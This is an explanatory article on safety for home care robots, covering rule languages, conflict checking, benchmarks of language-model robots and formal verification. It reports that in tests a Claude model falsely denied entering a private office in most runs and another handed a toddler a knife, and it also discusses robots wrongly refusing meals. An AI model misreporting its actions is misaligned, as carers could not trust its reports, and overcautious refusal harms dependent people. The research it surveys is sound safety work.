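The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who helped design Getir Yaman and colleagues' rule language strongly preferred "unless" because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. The language includes "unless" but fixes its meaning, so that if several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one.

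Such a rule is easy to get wrong in software. In Getir Yaman's model of the dressing robot, the robot opens the curtains only if the person is neither underdressed nor highly distressed. It would therefore refuse a highly distressed person, although Townsend's rule requires it to open the curtains for them. Software that compares the model with the rule should find this error, if somebody has included the rule.

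### How a tool finds two rules that conflict

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a TIAGo that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta. The robot can also call for emergency support. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke detector goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
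- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule is sensible by itself. To check them together, a tool translates both into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes in which time passes in equal steps. A program called a model checker then searches all possible behaviours for a sequence of events after which the robot cannot obey both rules.

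The robot's rules about when to call can conflict. Suppose the person falls and refuses help at minute 0, so the robot must not call until minute 4. If the smoke detector goes off at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3. The rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the refusal, because the deadline for calling then falls before the ban ends.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has at least a minute left to report the fire. But even when there is no fire, the rule would then prevent the robot from calling against the person's wishes for only one minute. An explicit exception for the smoke alarm would solve the problem without this side effect. Another approach is to give each rule a priority, as the developers of the home robot Care-O-bot did.

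A second tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), examines the whole set of rules at once. It also looks for redundant rules, rules that still allow something harmful, and rules that prevent the robot from doing its job. It found a serious fault in the rule about falls, which prevented the robot from calling for help if the person was unconscious and couldn't assent. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that it bans the call only if the person is responsive and refuses. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

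A badly designed robot can break rules even when they are consistent. In one version of the design, the robot finished its current job before responding to an emergency. The checking tool produced a sequence in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot abandoned the ingredients three minutes after the fall and called for help two minutes later, missing the four-minute deadline.

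### Lunch is in the kitchen and the dog is in the doorway

Suppose the person in the flat asks the robot to bring food at once. The robot is in the hallway, and the dog is lying in the kitchen doorway. The person needs to eat within 10 minutes, and the robot needs 4 minutes to fetch the food once the doorway is clear, so one rule requires it to enter the kitchen within 6 minutes. A second rule forbids it to enter while the dog is in the doorway. If the dog stays there for more than 6 minutes, the robot can't obey both rules.

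A tool could easily miss this conflict if the first rule mentions only serving food and the second only entering the kitchen, because the two rules then have no event in common. Somebody has to write down that the robot must enter the kitchen to serve the food.

The robot has four main options.

Waiting is harmless if the dog soon gets up. But a person who has taken insulin may need to eat on time, and a hungry person with limited mobility may try to walk to the kitchen and trip over the dog. Under its fourth requirement, TIAGo also must not stand still for long away from its charger.

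**Taking another route** works if the kitchen has a second door, which many flats don't have. A detour of 12 metres each way adds about a minute and a half at TIAGo's top speed, which is acceptable here. The other route may be narrower, though, or the dog may get up and meet the robot there.

If a dog is in the doorway, the robot could take a few seconds to tell the person and ask them to call the dog. This may fail if the person can't speak clearly or the dog doesn't obey, and the person might get up to move the dog themselves. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) warns that a question can wrongly imply that the robot is willing to do something immoral. A robot that would refuse to push the dog therefore shouldn't ask, "Should I push the dog out of the way?"

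**Refusing** protects the dog but leaves the person hungry, and TIAGo's requirements wouldn't count this as a failure. Under the first requirement, a robot that takes food from the fridge must eventually bring it to the table. A robot that never reaches the fridge meets this requirement, and it meets the other three if it drives slowly back to its charger, even if it refuses at every meal.

The best plan is probably to ask straight away and wait while the person calls the dog, then take another route if there is one. If the robot still can't enter after 6 minutes, it should call a carer and tell the person that it has done so. Getir Yaman's language can express the last step with the word "otherwise":

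*when FoodRequested then EnterKitchen within 6 minutes otherwise CallCarer*

This removes the conflict because the robot now has something it can do if the dog doesn't move. If the carer lives half an hour away, the robot should call sooner.

### Who can give commands?

Briggs and Scheutz distinguish between supervisors and administrators. The robot has to do what a supervisor asks unless the task is reserved for administrators, who can order both kinds of task. In the flat, the resident could be a supervisor, and a relative or professional carer could be an administrator who can also change the rules about medicines or emergency calls.

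A visitor might have neither role. The robot could still bring them a glass of water if the resident has allowed it, but it shouldn't follow them out of the front door. But anyone should be able to trigger a safe stop, since anyone near the robot could get hurt.

The speaker's role alone doesn't determine whether a robot should carry out a request. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a contractor who asks a robot for another plank, and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask for a plank, but not for one from that fence. In another example, a care-home resident asks a robot for help in their room when the robot is supposed to be available in the common area. The resident may be entitled to help from someone, even if this robot should stay where it is.

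It makes more sense to restrict the tasks a child can order a robot to do than to ban all commands from children. *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Scheutz, 2016) gives the example of a preschooler who tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. A complete ban would prevent this, but it would also stop a child from sending the robot to help a grandparent who has fallen.

### Autonomy and protection

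Requests from a person with dementia are harder, because the robot is in the person's home to serve them. Scheutz mentions a forgetful owner who asks a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washing machine. Washing them again wastes some water, but refusing may humiliate the owner, so the robot might as well say that the clothes are clean and then wash them anyway.

A wrong decision could do more harm if someone asks for lunch an hour after the robot served it. The robot's log shows that it delivered the food, but not that the person ate it. Serving a second meal is usually less harmful than leaving someone hungry. If overeating is dangerous for this person, the robot could offer a small snack and tell the carer.

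Protection can also conflict with a person's wish to be left alone. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a user who asks a robot to stop monitoring their vital signs while their health risk is high. Townsend and colleagues discuss people who refuse to take medicine or get dressed, and leave the people who write the rules to judge whether autonomy or safety matters more in each situation. This is realistic, but two groups could then write opposite rules for the same robot.

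Whether a robot should respect a person's risky choice depends partly on whether the person understands the risk, and their understanding can change during the day. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that a robot needs to assess a person's ability to do a task and their current state, such as tiredness. Judging whether someone understands a risk is much harder than detecting tiredness, and a robot that misjudged it could overrule a competent adult in their own home. Slavkovik's condition that the user accepts liability doesn't work well for a person with dementia, who may agree without understanding what they are accepting.

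*Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a robot that acts as a "moral avatar" by following its user's values. A resident could decide in advance, for example, whether the robot may call a carer even if they object at the time. This works well for people whose values are stable. But a person with dementia may now want something different from what they chose five years ago, so a rule must still specify which wish counts.

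### How people react when a robot refuses

Most experiments on robots refusing requests have used harmless tasks. In studies by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot had just built the red tower and protested when told to knock it down. If participants insisted, it showed signs of distress, and after three repeated requests it obeyed. About a third to a half of the participants gave up before then. Some also gave up when the robot didn't look human and when the protests were written. A hidden experimenter controlled the robots, so the studies tested people's reactions, not the robots' ability to recognise a bad command.

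Briggs and colleagues consider these results encouraging because they suggest that a robot can persuade people not to do something wrong. But a mistaken refusal might be just as persuasive. If a robot wrongly refused to bring people lunch and a third of them gave up, that third would go hungry, and the robot might record only that they had withdrawn the request.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people see the robot. In an online experiment, 58 US adults watched videos in which someone asked a robot to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot responded with a mild question or a blunt rebuke. Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less afterwards. They found the mild question somewhat too soft for the wallet request, but this didn't clearly reduce how much they liked the robot. So a home robot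 that is unsure how serious a request is should probably start politely.

The participants were between 21 and 61 years old, and none of them depended on the robot in the video. Someone who needs a robot to bring every meal may find even a polite refusal frightening, and can't leave the situation as the participants could by closing the browser.

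## What changes when a language model interprets the request?

TIAGo accepts only four commands, so a tester could try all 84 possible sequences of one to three requests. A language model removes this limit. It is a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a given text fittingly, so it can turn "I'm starving" into a plan that starts at the fridge, although nobody programmed a response to that sentence.

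Testers cannot try every request that a language model might have to interpret. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in 10¹⁸ is a sensible request, that leaves a trillion to test.

### How a sentence becomes a movement

Some robots use two neural networks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a pair that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps from the request and camera images. A vision-language-action model turns each step into movements of the arms and legs, while the reasoning model tracks progress and corrects steps that fail. With this system, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 can put a watering can into a particular bin on a shelf when told to. Longer jobs take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

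In other designs, the request goes straight into the vision-language-action model, so there is usually no written plan for a person or program to check before the arm moves. General-purpose models can also control robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which OpenAI's Astra beat specialised vision-language-action models at handling objects.

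The wording of a request can greatly affect whether a robot carries it out. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 on a simulated stove. The model turned the stove on every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Another model's success rate varied by up to 61 percentage points with the wording, even though it had trained on rephrased instructions. A stove that stays off is harmless, but the same weakness could affect requests such as "switch off the hot plate" or "let go of my arm".

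Cui's remedy is to have a language model rewrite each instruction before the robot acts on it. The rewriting follows ten to twenty rules, which a language model derived from phrasings that had worked or failed in training tasks. This raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks it had trained on. But rewriting can introduce errors, for example if "warm the soup a little" becomes "heat the soup".

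### Safe movements towards a harmful goal

A harmless request can still lead to an unsafe movement. For example, a person might ask for lunch, and the robot might hit them with its elbow while putting down the bowl. A motion filter can prevent this.

A filter doesn't help if the goal is harmful. Rachman and colleagues imagine a request for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot could fill the tub with scalding water and gently lower a frail person into it while keeping every separation distance, because the filter's equations contain no term for water temperature. The same request could be safe from someone who can test the water and climb out, so the robot has to consider who is asking.

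Some hazards remain after the robot has finished. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) therefore requires that neither the robot's actions nor the state they leave behind create a hazard. In one of its examples, the robot completes the task but leaves a fire risk. In the flat, this could happen if the robot served the soup but left the stove on under the empty pan.

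### When the model only answers questions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that measure how well models recognise physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues present version 2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They used AI models to turn injury reports from US emergency departments into short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from their grandmother's pill case in their mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity and predict how an action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

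The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images, each with a limit on what the robot can do, such as the weight it can lift with one arm. The table shows results from September 2025.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct (same average) |
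| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | 38.6% to 75% violations, depending on the model |

The models did worse on tasks closer to a robot's work. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres. Smaller models, which respond faster and are easier to run on the robot, generally scored lower.

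These models are now more than a year old. Parada describes ER 2 as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far in tests of how well it follows safety constraints and responds to people nearby. The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities would help with the bath, because the robot may lack information about how well the person tolerates heat.

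Evidence that a model speaks appropriately is less relevant to physical safety, because a robot can speak politely and still hand a child a cup of hot coffee. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that an earlier reasoning model complied well with policies against hate speech, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information. This doesn't support the paper's inference that robots will foster safe interactions with people.

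A robot that uses a language model may also treat some people worse than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on decisions a robot might make, such as how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show and how to help in a home or a rescue. It calls for routine risk assessments of such robots. It also cites an earlier finding that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. If a robot slows down only for what its software classifies as a person, such an error could cause it to hit some people at higher speed.

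### When the model controls a robot

Models that answer questions well can still act dangerously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in written versions of these situations, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A carer relying on such a robot's reports might not learn what had gone wrong.

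The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so a home robot would not necessarily bring knives to toddlers 30% of the time. But the written and simulated tests used the same situations, so the difference between their results is good evidence that question-and-answer scores can greatly overstate a robot's safety.

Household benchmarks test planning in simulation. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) covers 750 tasks with obvious and hidden hazards, and evaluates nine agent designs, each with four language models. *IS-Bench* (2025) also checks how the agent handles risks while it works. It found that even the best models didn't consistently notice and reduce risks, and suggested that the main cause was poor perception and awareness of danger.

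*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks whose results suggest a different cause. The benchmark scored perception, planning and execution separately, and many agents perceived a hazard but then failed to plan or act safely. The ASIMOV results fit both explanations, since models did worse with videos than with text, and worse at judging actions than at naming risks.

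In IS-Bench's simulator, only the agent's own actions change the environment. A dog can't wander into the kitchen halfway through a task, for example, so the benchmark can't test whether the agent would change its plan in response.

The RoboRisk benchmark tests newer models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) reports that RoboRisk covers requests the robot should refuse, plans that need repair, hazards during execution and tasks that require memory of earlier steps. Huang tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found generally high harm rates. However, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to manipulate it with disguised harmful requests in another benchmark.

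To test refusals on real two-armed robots, the group Robocurve gave five deliberately hazardous tasks to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations of model and task produced only two refusals in 280 trials. Some of the remaining trials may have caused no harm because the robot failed at the task, but such failures can't be relied on as a safeguard.

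### Written rules

One remedy is to give the model a list of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared several constitutions on the first ASIMOV benchmark, using questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the desired ones 87.6% of the time with the three laws of robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The best AI-generated constitution raised this to 94.7%, which more than halved the errors.

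GPT-4 Turbo improved only from 92.0% to 93.2%, and two other generated constitutions gave worse results than Asimov's laws. Both models are old and were tested only on answering questions. A rule that improves a model's answer about a knife may not help a robot that hasn't detected a nearby toddler.

These constitutions also differ from the hand-written rules for the curtains and the smoke alarm, which refer to specific events and have fixed meanings. A constitution might tell the robot to "avoid unnecessary risk", and the model has to decide what that means each time. This makes the rule useful in situations its writers didn't foresee, but a checking tool can't search it for conflicts the way it can search the hand-written rules.

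### A second model that reviews the plan

Huang's LEASH uses a second model to review the task as a whole, each action, and each irreversible operation. This model uses the visual context and the same safety policy as the planner. For the bath, the first review could address how hot the water should be. Later reviews could detect that the robot has opened only the hot tap, and check the temperature before the robot lowers the person into the water.

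LEASH reduced harm with all six models, in simulation and on physical robots. The robots still completed most of the tasks they could complete without it, and the reviews added little time. These tests are better evidence than a constitution's score on written questions, because the models had to act and respond to the results.

How much the review helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes something harmful once in 100 requests and the reviewer misses one in ten harmful proposals. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful proposal gets through once in 1,000 requests. But if the table hides the toddler from the only camera, both models will probably miss the child, and the review won't help.

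Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining its on-device vision-language-action model with a reasoning model that assesses hazards. The company evaluated the on-device model mainly on tasks for stationary two-armed robots, so those tests don't cover the risks of a robot driving or walking around a flat.

A reasoning model can also respond to people's movements. Parada reports that ER 2 can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A home robot therefore needs a separate protective stop.

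### Translating the request into logic

A language model can also translate an instruction into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. An ordinary program can then check whether the robot's plan satisfies the formula. Even when this check is exact, the model may have mistranslated the instruction.

Suppose the person says, "Stay out of the kitchen until the dog has left." Let *R* mean that the robot is in the kitchen and *D* that the dog is. One translation is:

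¬*R* U ¬*D*

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula requires the robot to stay out until the dog leaves for the first time. If the dog leaves and comes straight back, the robot may still go in. Another translation is:

□(*D* → ¬*R*)

The symbol □ means "always", and → means "if… then". The robot must now never be in the kitchen at the same time as the dog. This covers the case where the dog comes back, but if the dog follows the robot into the kitchen, the robot immediately breaks the rule, even if it has done nothing wrong.

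The person may not have thought about either case. Few users could choose between the formulas, but the robot could ask, "Should I come out if the dog comes back?"

Translation also does little about hazards that the instruction doesn't mention. Someone who asks for a hot bath probably won't specify a maximum temperature, so the limit has to come from a separate rule or from the model's general knowledge.

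### Training with a penalty for unsafe answers

Developers can also change the model itself. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini reasoning model with only 200 images, each paired with a physical constraint. The model learned from worked examples to list the objects in the image, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a score for each, and penalized any answer that pointed to a forbidden object.

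Despite being trained on so little data, the model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models in the comparison. Its written reasoning became 50% shorter on average, and its accuracy at pointing to objects didn't change significantly. However, the researchers generated the training images with the same method as the benchmark's images, so the improvement may be smaller on photographs of real kitchens. The model also only pointed at objects and didn't pick them up.

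A penalty doesn't rule out unsafe behaviour. Suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 10 if it causes harm. On average, it gains by acting whenever the chance of harm is below 10%. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.1%, but the model may then learn to refuse any task involving hot soup. Developers have to set the penalty high enough to prevent harm without making the robot useless.

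In *IS-Bench*, asking a model to reason about safety, without additional training, made agents safer but also lowered the share of tasks they completed.

### Unforeseen hazards and repeated errors

The main advantage of these models is recognising hazards that nobody listed. TIAGo's program contains no rule about pills or electrical sockets, and a team writing rules by hand would have to anticipate these and thousands of other hazards. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, Gemini Robotics 1.5 analyses a video of a child near a socket, identifies the risk of electric shock and estimates the last moment to intervene. The leading models' 92.3% score on written injury scenarios is good evidence that they have much of the necessary general knowledge.

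But suppose a robot gets 50 requests a day and one in 100 would be harmful in context. If the model misses 7.7% of these, the error rate on the written scenarios, the robot will accept a harmful request about once every 26 days. Across 82,000 robots, that is about 3,200 harmful requests accepted a day. The number of injuries could be lower because not every mistake injures someone, or higher because models are worse at recognising danger in videos.

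Wrongly refusing a harmless request could also cause someone to miss a meal. If the same model refuses 1% of harmless requests, each robot will do so about every other day, or about 13 times for every harmful request it accepts.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the reasoning model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. This would include bathing a frail person.

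A sensible design lets the model add precautions but not remove them. It could refuse a request, ask a question or lower the bath temperature, but it couldn't disable the protective stop or raise the maximum temperature. Popular AI concludes from the tests with real arms that a model's refusals are a weak safety barrier. For the bath, a valve that mixes hot and cold water could limit the temperature even if the model made a mistake. The model would still be useful because, unlike the valve, it could take into account that the person felt faint in yesterday's bath.

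## What can model checking show about a home robot?

Calinescu and colleagues used model checking, which searches every behaviour of a model, to find the conflict between the smoke alarm and a person who refuses help. The same method can check whether a stated property always holds when someone asks for lunch, wherever the dog goes.

### A flat with eight states

A tiny model of the flat is enough to show how the search works. It records whether the person has asked for food, whether the robot is at its charger, in the kitchen or at the table, and whether the dog is in the kitchen or the living room. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or states. Time passes in steps, and at each step:

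- The person may ask for food if the robot is at its charger.
- If the person has asked and the dog is not in the kitchen, the robot goes from the charger to the kitchen. One step later it is at the table with the food, and after another step it is back at the charger and the request is over.
- The dog may stay where it is or change rooms.

The robot never leaves its charger without a request, so the model can reach only eight of the 12 states. An engineer could ask the model checker to confirm the earlier rule that the robot (*R*) and the dog (*D*) are never in the kitchen together:

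□(*D* → ¬*R*)

The property is false, and the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that breaks it:

| Step | Person | Robot | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | has not asked | charger | living room |
| 1 | has asked | charger | living room |
| 2 | has asked | kitchen | kitchen |

At step 1 the kitchen is empty, so the robot sets off, and the dog sets off at the same time. A tester would see this only if the dog happened to move at that moment.

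The engineer might now weaken the property so that the robot only has to stay out if the dog is already there. With ∧ for "and" and ○ for "at the next step", this is □((*D* ∧ ¬*R*) → ○¬*R*). The model satisfies this property only because it requires less, and the dog can still end up under the robot's wheels.

A second property is that the food arrives. If *A* means that the person has asked and *T* that the robot is at the table, the formula is □(*A* → ◇*T*), where ◇ means "eventually". This is false too, because the dog may lie in the kitchen forever. The engineer can exclude that case by assuming that the dog is out of the kitchen again and again:

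□◇¬*D* → □(*A* → ◇*T*)

This property holds, but it guarantees nothing if the dog stays put. It also sets no deadline, so lunch can arrive at any later time and still satisfy it.

To check such a formula, the program builds a second state machine that accepts only the runs that break the property, and combines it with the model. If no path runs through the combination, the property holds. Dixon explains this in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* with an even smaller model, in which a person can send a robot to the kitchen. The model checker NuSMV confirmed that the robot always gets there, and that it then stays there forever, because the model contains no way out. Checking a few unwanted properties, like the second, is an easy way to find mistakes in a model.

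Each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double the number of states, so 20 more facts could turn eight states into about eight million. Engineers call this problem state explosion.

### The Care-O-bot's rules

The most detailed studies of a real home robot took place in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors. The sensors detect, for example, that the fridge door is open or that someone is on the sofa. One of the robots there is Care-O-bot, which is mobile and has an arm and a tray.

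Care-O-bot chooses among 31 default behaviours, each made up of a condition and a list of actions. *The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, describes one of them. If the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the person, it drives to the living room and says, "The fridge door is open!" It then lets the person send it to the kitchen or have it wait.

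The robot carries out one behaviour at a time. If several conditions are true, it picks the behaviour with the highest priority.

| Behaviour | Priority | Can a more important one interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the doorbell | 80 | No |
| Answer the doorbell | 70 | No |
| Report an open fridge door | 60 | No |
| Remind the person about the 5 pm medicine | 50 | Yes |
| Go to the kitchen, the sofa or the table | 40 | Yes |
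| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |

An open fridge door can therefore interrupt a reminder to take medicine. Users can add their own rules, but Dixon notes that these all have priority zero. A reminder that a user adds to take a pill at 2 pm ranks below the robot's suggestion to watch television.

### Four properties that held

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014), Webster, Dixon and colleagues rewrote the robot's 31 rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. Brahms also uses if-then rules, so most of the 31 needed only one Brahms rule each. An existing program then translated the result for SPIN, a model checker that engineers have used on flood barriers and space missions.

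The model also includes the house, a clock and a person. The person can watch television, move to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, extended the modelled afternoon from 6 pm to 9 pm and checked four properties:

1. If the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
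2. If the person tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
3. If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on and the robot hasn't yet asked whether they want to watch together, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks.
4. At 5 pm, the robot eventually registers that the medicine is due.

All four held, and SPIN needed between 10 and 18 seconds for each.

None of the four formulas is about hurting anyone. The fourth is also weaker than the requirement it is meant to express, that the robot should remind the person to take the medicine. A robot satisfies the formula even if it registers that the medicine is due and then goes to answer the door without giving the reminder.

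### The same rules with a doorbell

Dixon and colleagues translated the rules by hand for NuSMV and made different assumptions about the house. In the 2014 model, the doorbell never rang, only one behaviour could be due at a time, and the priorities had no effect. In the new model, the doorbell, the television, the sofa and the fridge door could change at any moment, and behaviours could interrupt each other.

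| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open, the robot eventually reports it | False |
| The same, once the robot has selected this behaviour | True |
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually arrives | False |
| The same, once the robot has selected this behaviour | False |
| If someone has been watching television, the robot eventually suggests watching together | False |
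| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the software then records this | True |
| An open fridge door interrupts a trip to the kitchen | True |

After the house changed, the researchers could no longer prove any of the properties from 2014, even though the robot's rules were the same.

Some of the new failures are far-fetched, because the model allows the doorbell to ring at every moment forever. An engineer could exclude that with an assumption like the one about the dog. But a single ordinary event, such as a fridge alert, can also cause a failure. The alert cancels any pending trip to the sofa, the table or the charger. If the person sends the robot to the sofa while the fridge door is open, the robot reports the door and then has no instruction to continue to the sofa. The person has to ask again, which is a nuisance for most people and a real problem for someone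 who has trouble speaking.

This more demanding model had 130,593 reachable states, a fifth as many as the 2014 version. The hand translation left out short waits and the parts of Brahms that the rules didn't need. State explosion therefore depends on how much irrelevant detail the model includes, as well as on how freely the people and the house behave.

### Three more realistic residents

Webster and colleagues then tried to make their model of the person more realistic. Someone lived in the Robot House for about four and a half days while 59 sensors recorded what they did. Software turned the readings into a log of 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity such as preparing a hot drink. If the person was in bed and had switched off the lamp, the software classified them as asleep.

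The researchers used this log to build three new versions of the person.

| What the person does | States per property | Time per property | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among six options (original) | 302,160–576,317 | 10–18 s | about 0.4 GB |
| Repeats the first 21 hours of the log | 45,272–114,501 | 3–8 s | 0.7–1.5 GB |
| Chooses among 26 activities | 1.1–1.3 million | 104–111 s | 1.1–1.2 GB |
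| Chooses among 133 combinations of activities | 4.2–4.6 million | 848–872 s | 5.4–6.2 GB |

The first refinement makes the modelled person repeat the logged actions at the logged times. The full log was too big for the translated model because SPIN allows only 255 distinct names of a certain kind. The researchers therefore used the first 21 hours. No choices remain, so the search covers a single run. This refinement is mainly useful for testing the model. If a property holds in the model but the real robot broke it during those 21 hours, the model is wrong.

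The second refinement lets the person do the recorded activities in any order. The third allows for activities that overlap, such as being in the bathroom and using the toilet, by treating each combination in the log as a separate option. Checking the first property on this version needed 15 times as many states as on the original and took 88 times as long.

All four properties held in every version. Webster and colleagues conclude that the models together provide more assurance than any one of them, which is fair for the person's habits. But most of the new activities don't affect whether the robot can carry out requests. It can drive to the kitchen in much the same way whether someone is making tea or sitting on the sofa. The doorbell matters far more. A search of 130,593 states that included it found failures that a search of 4.5 million states did not.

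The person in these models is also cooperative, and always accepts when the robot suggests watching television together. In the published extracts, the television rule and the tray rule both have a priority of 10, although their priorities on the real robot are 30 and zero. This suggests the 2015 models still left out the conflicts between behaviours that made the properties fail in NuSMV.

A model could instead let the person and the dog do anything, but it would usually have too many states to check. If the robot, the person and the dog can each be at any of 100 places in the flat, and the dog can face four ways and be asleep or awake, the model has eight million states before it includes any requests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which engineers state their assumptions about the person and verify the robot only under those assumptions. If the person does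 something else, the guarantee no longer applies. They also point out that there is no model of a "typical" human, since people differ in age, ability and background.

In a model of the flat, it makes sense to put no constraints on events that could stop or endanger the robot, such as the dog's movements, a fall or a doorbell, and to simplify everything else. Four days of one person's life are unlikely to include all of those events, so somebody has to add them to the model by hand.

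### Speed against service time

An ordinary model checker treats a dog that leaves the kitchen after a minute and a dog that never leaves as equally possible. A probabilistic model checker accounts for how likely each choice is. Suppose the dog in the kitchen doorway has a 20% chance of leaving in any given minute. The chance that it is still there after six minutes is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the robot has a 74% chance of entering within the six minutes in the earlier example. If the dog has only a 10% chance of leaving each minute, the robot's chance drops to 47%. The arithmetic is exact, but someone still has to know how likely the dog is to leave.

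*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to study a robot that serves a person with memory loss. The two share a floor of 7 × 7 squares. The person moves at random, and the robot must reach them in time without running out of battery. The researchers combined six speed limits with ten limits on service time and repeated the checks for nine starting levels of charge. Each check took 10 seconds to a minute.

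Instead of following a written control program, the robot in the model makes the move that PRISM picks at each step as having the best chance of success. PRISM then reports the probability of success from the worst starting position. No control program could do better from that position, so this probability is an upper limit. If it is too low, the designer knows that better software won't help and that the robot needs a bigger battery or a higher speed limit.

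The robot could not serve the person within one step at the lowest speed. With more than five units of charge, three settings worked acceptably: a speed limit of 4 with four steps to serve the person, 3 with five steps, or 2 with six. The researchers preferred the last because slower movement is safer. Halving the speed limit from 4 to 2 thus makes the person wait only 50% longer. A designer could use this kind of result to argue for a slow robot.

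The study can't show how often the robot would hit the person, because the model leaves out any move that would cause an immediate collision. Morse and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing probabilities for the person's behaviour takes evidence or expert knowledge. Someone with memory loss might return repeatedly to the same cupboard rather than wander at random, which would make them easier to find but also more likely to be in the robot's way there.

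### Patients who get tired and change their minds

Statistical model checking simulates the model many times instead of searching it completely, and estimates the probability that a property holds from the share of runs in which it does. The model can therefore be a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which quantities such as speed, battery charge or fatigue change continuously according to equations.

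Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot that leads a patient along a hospital hallway. While a rested patient walks, their fatigue rises as

*F* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

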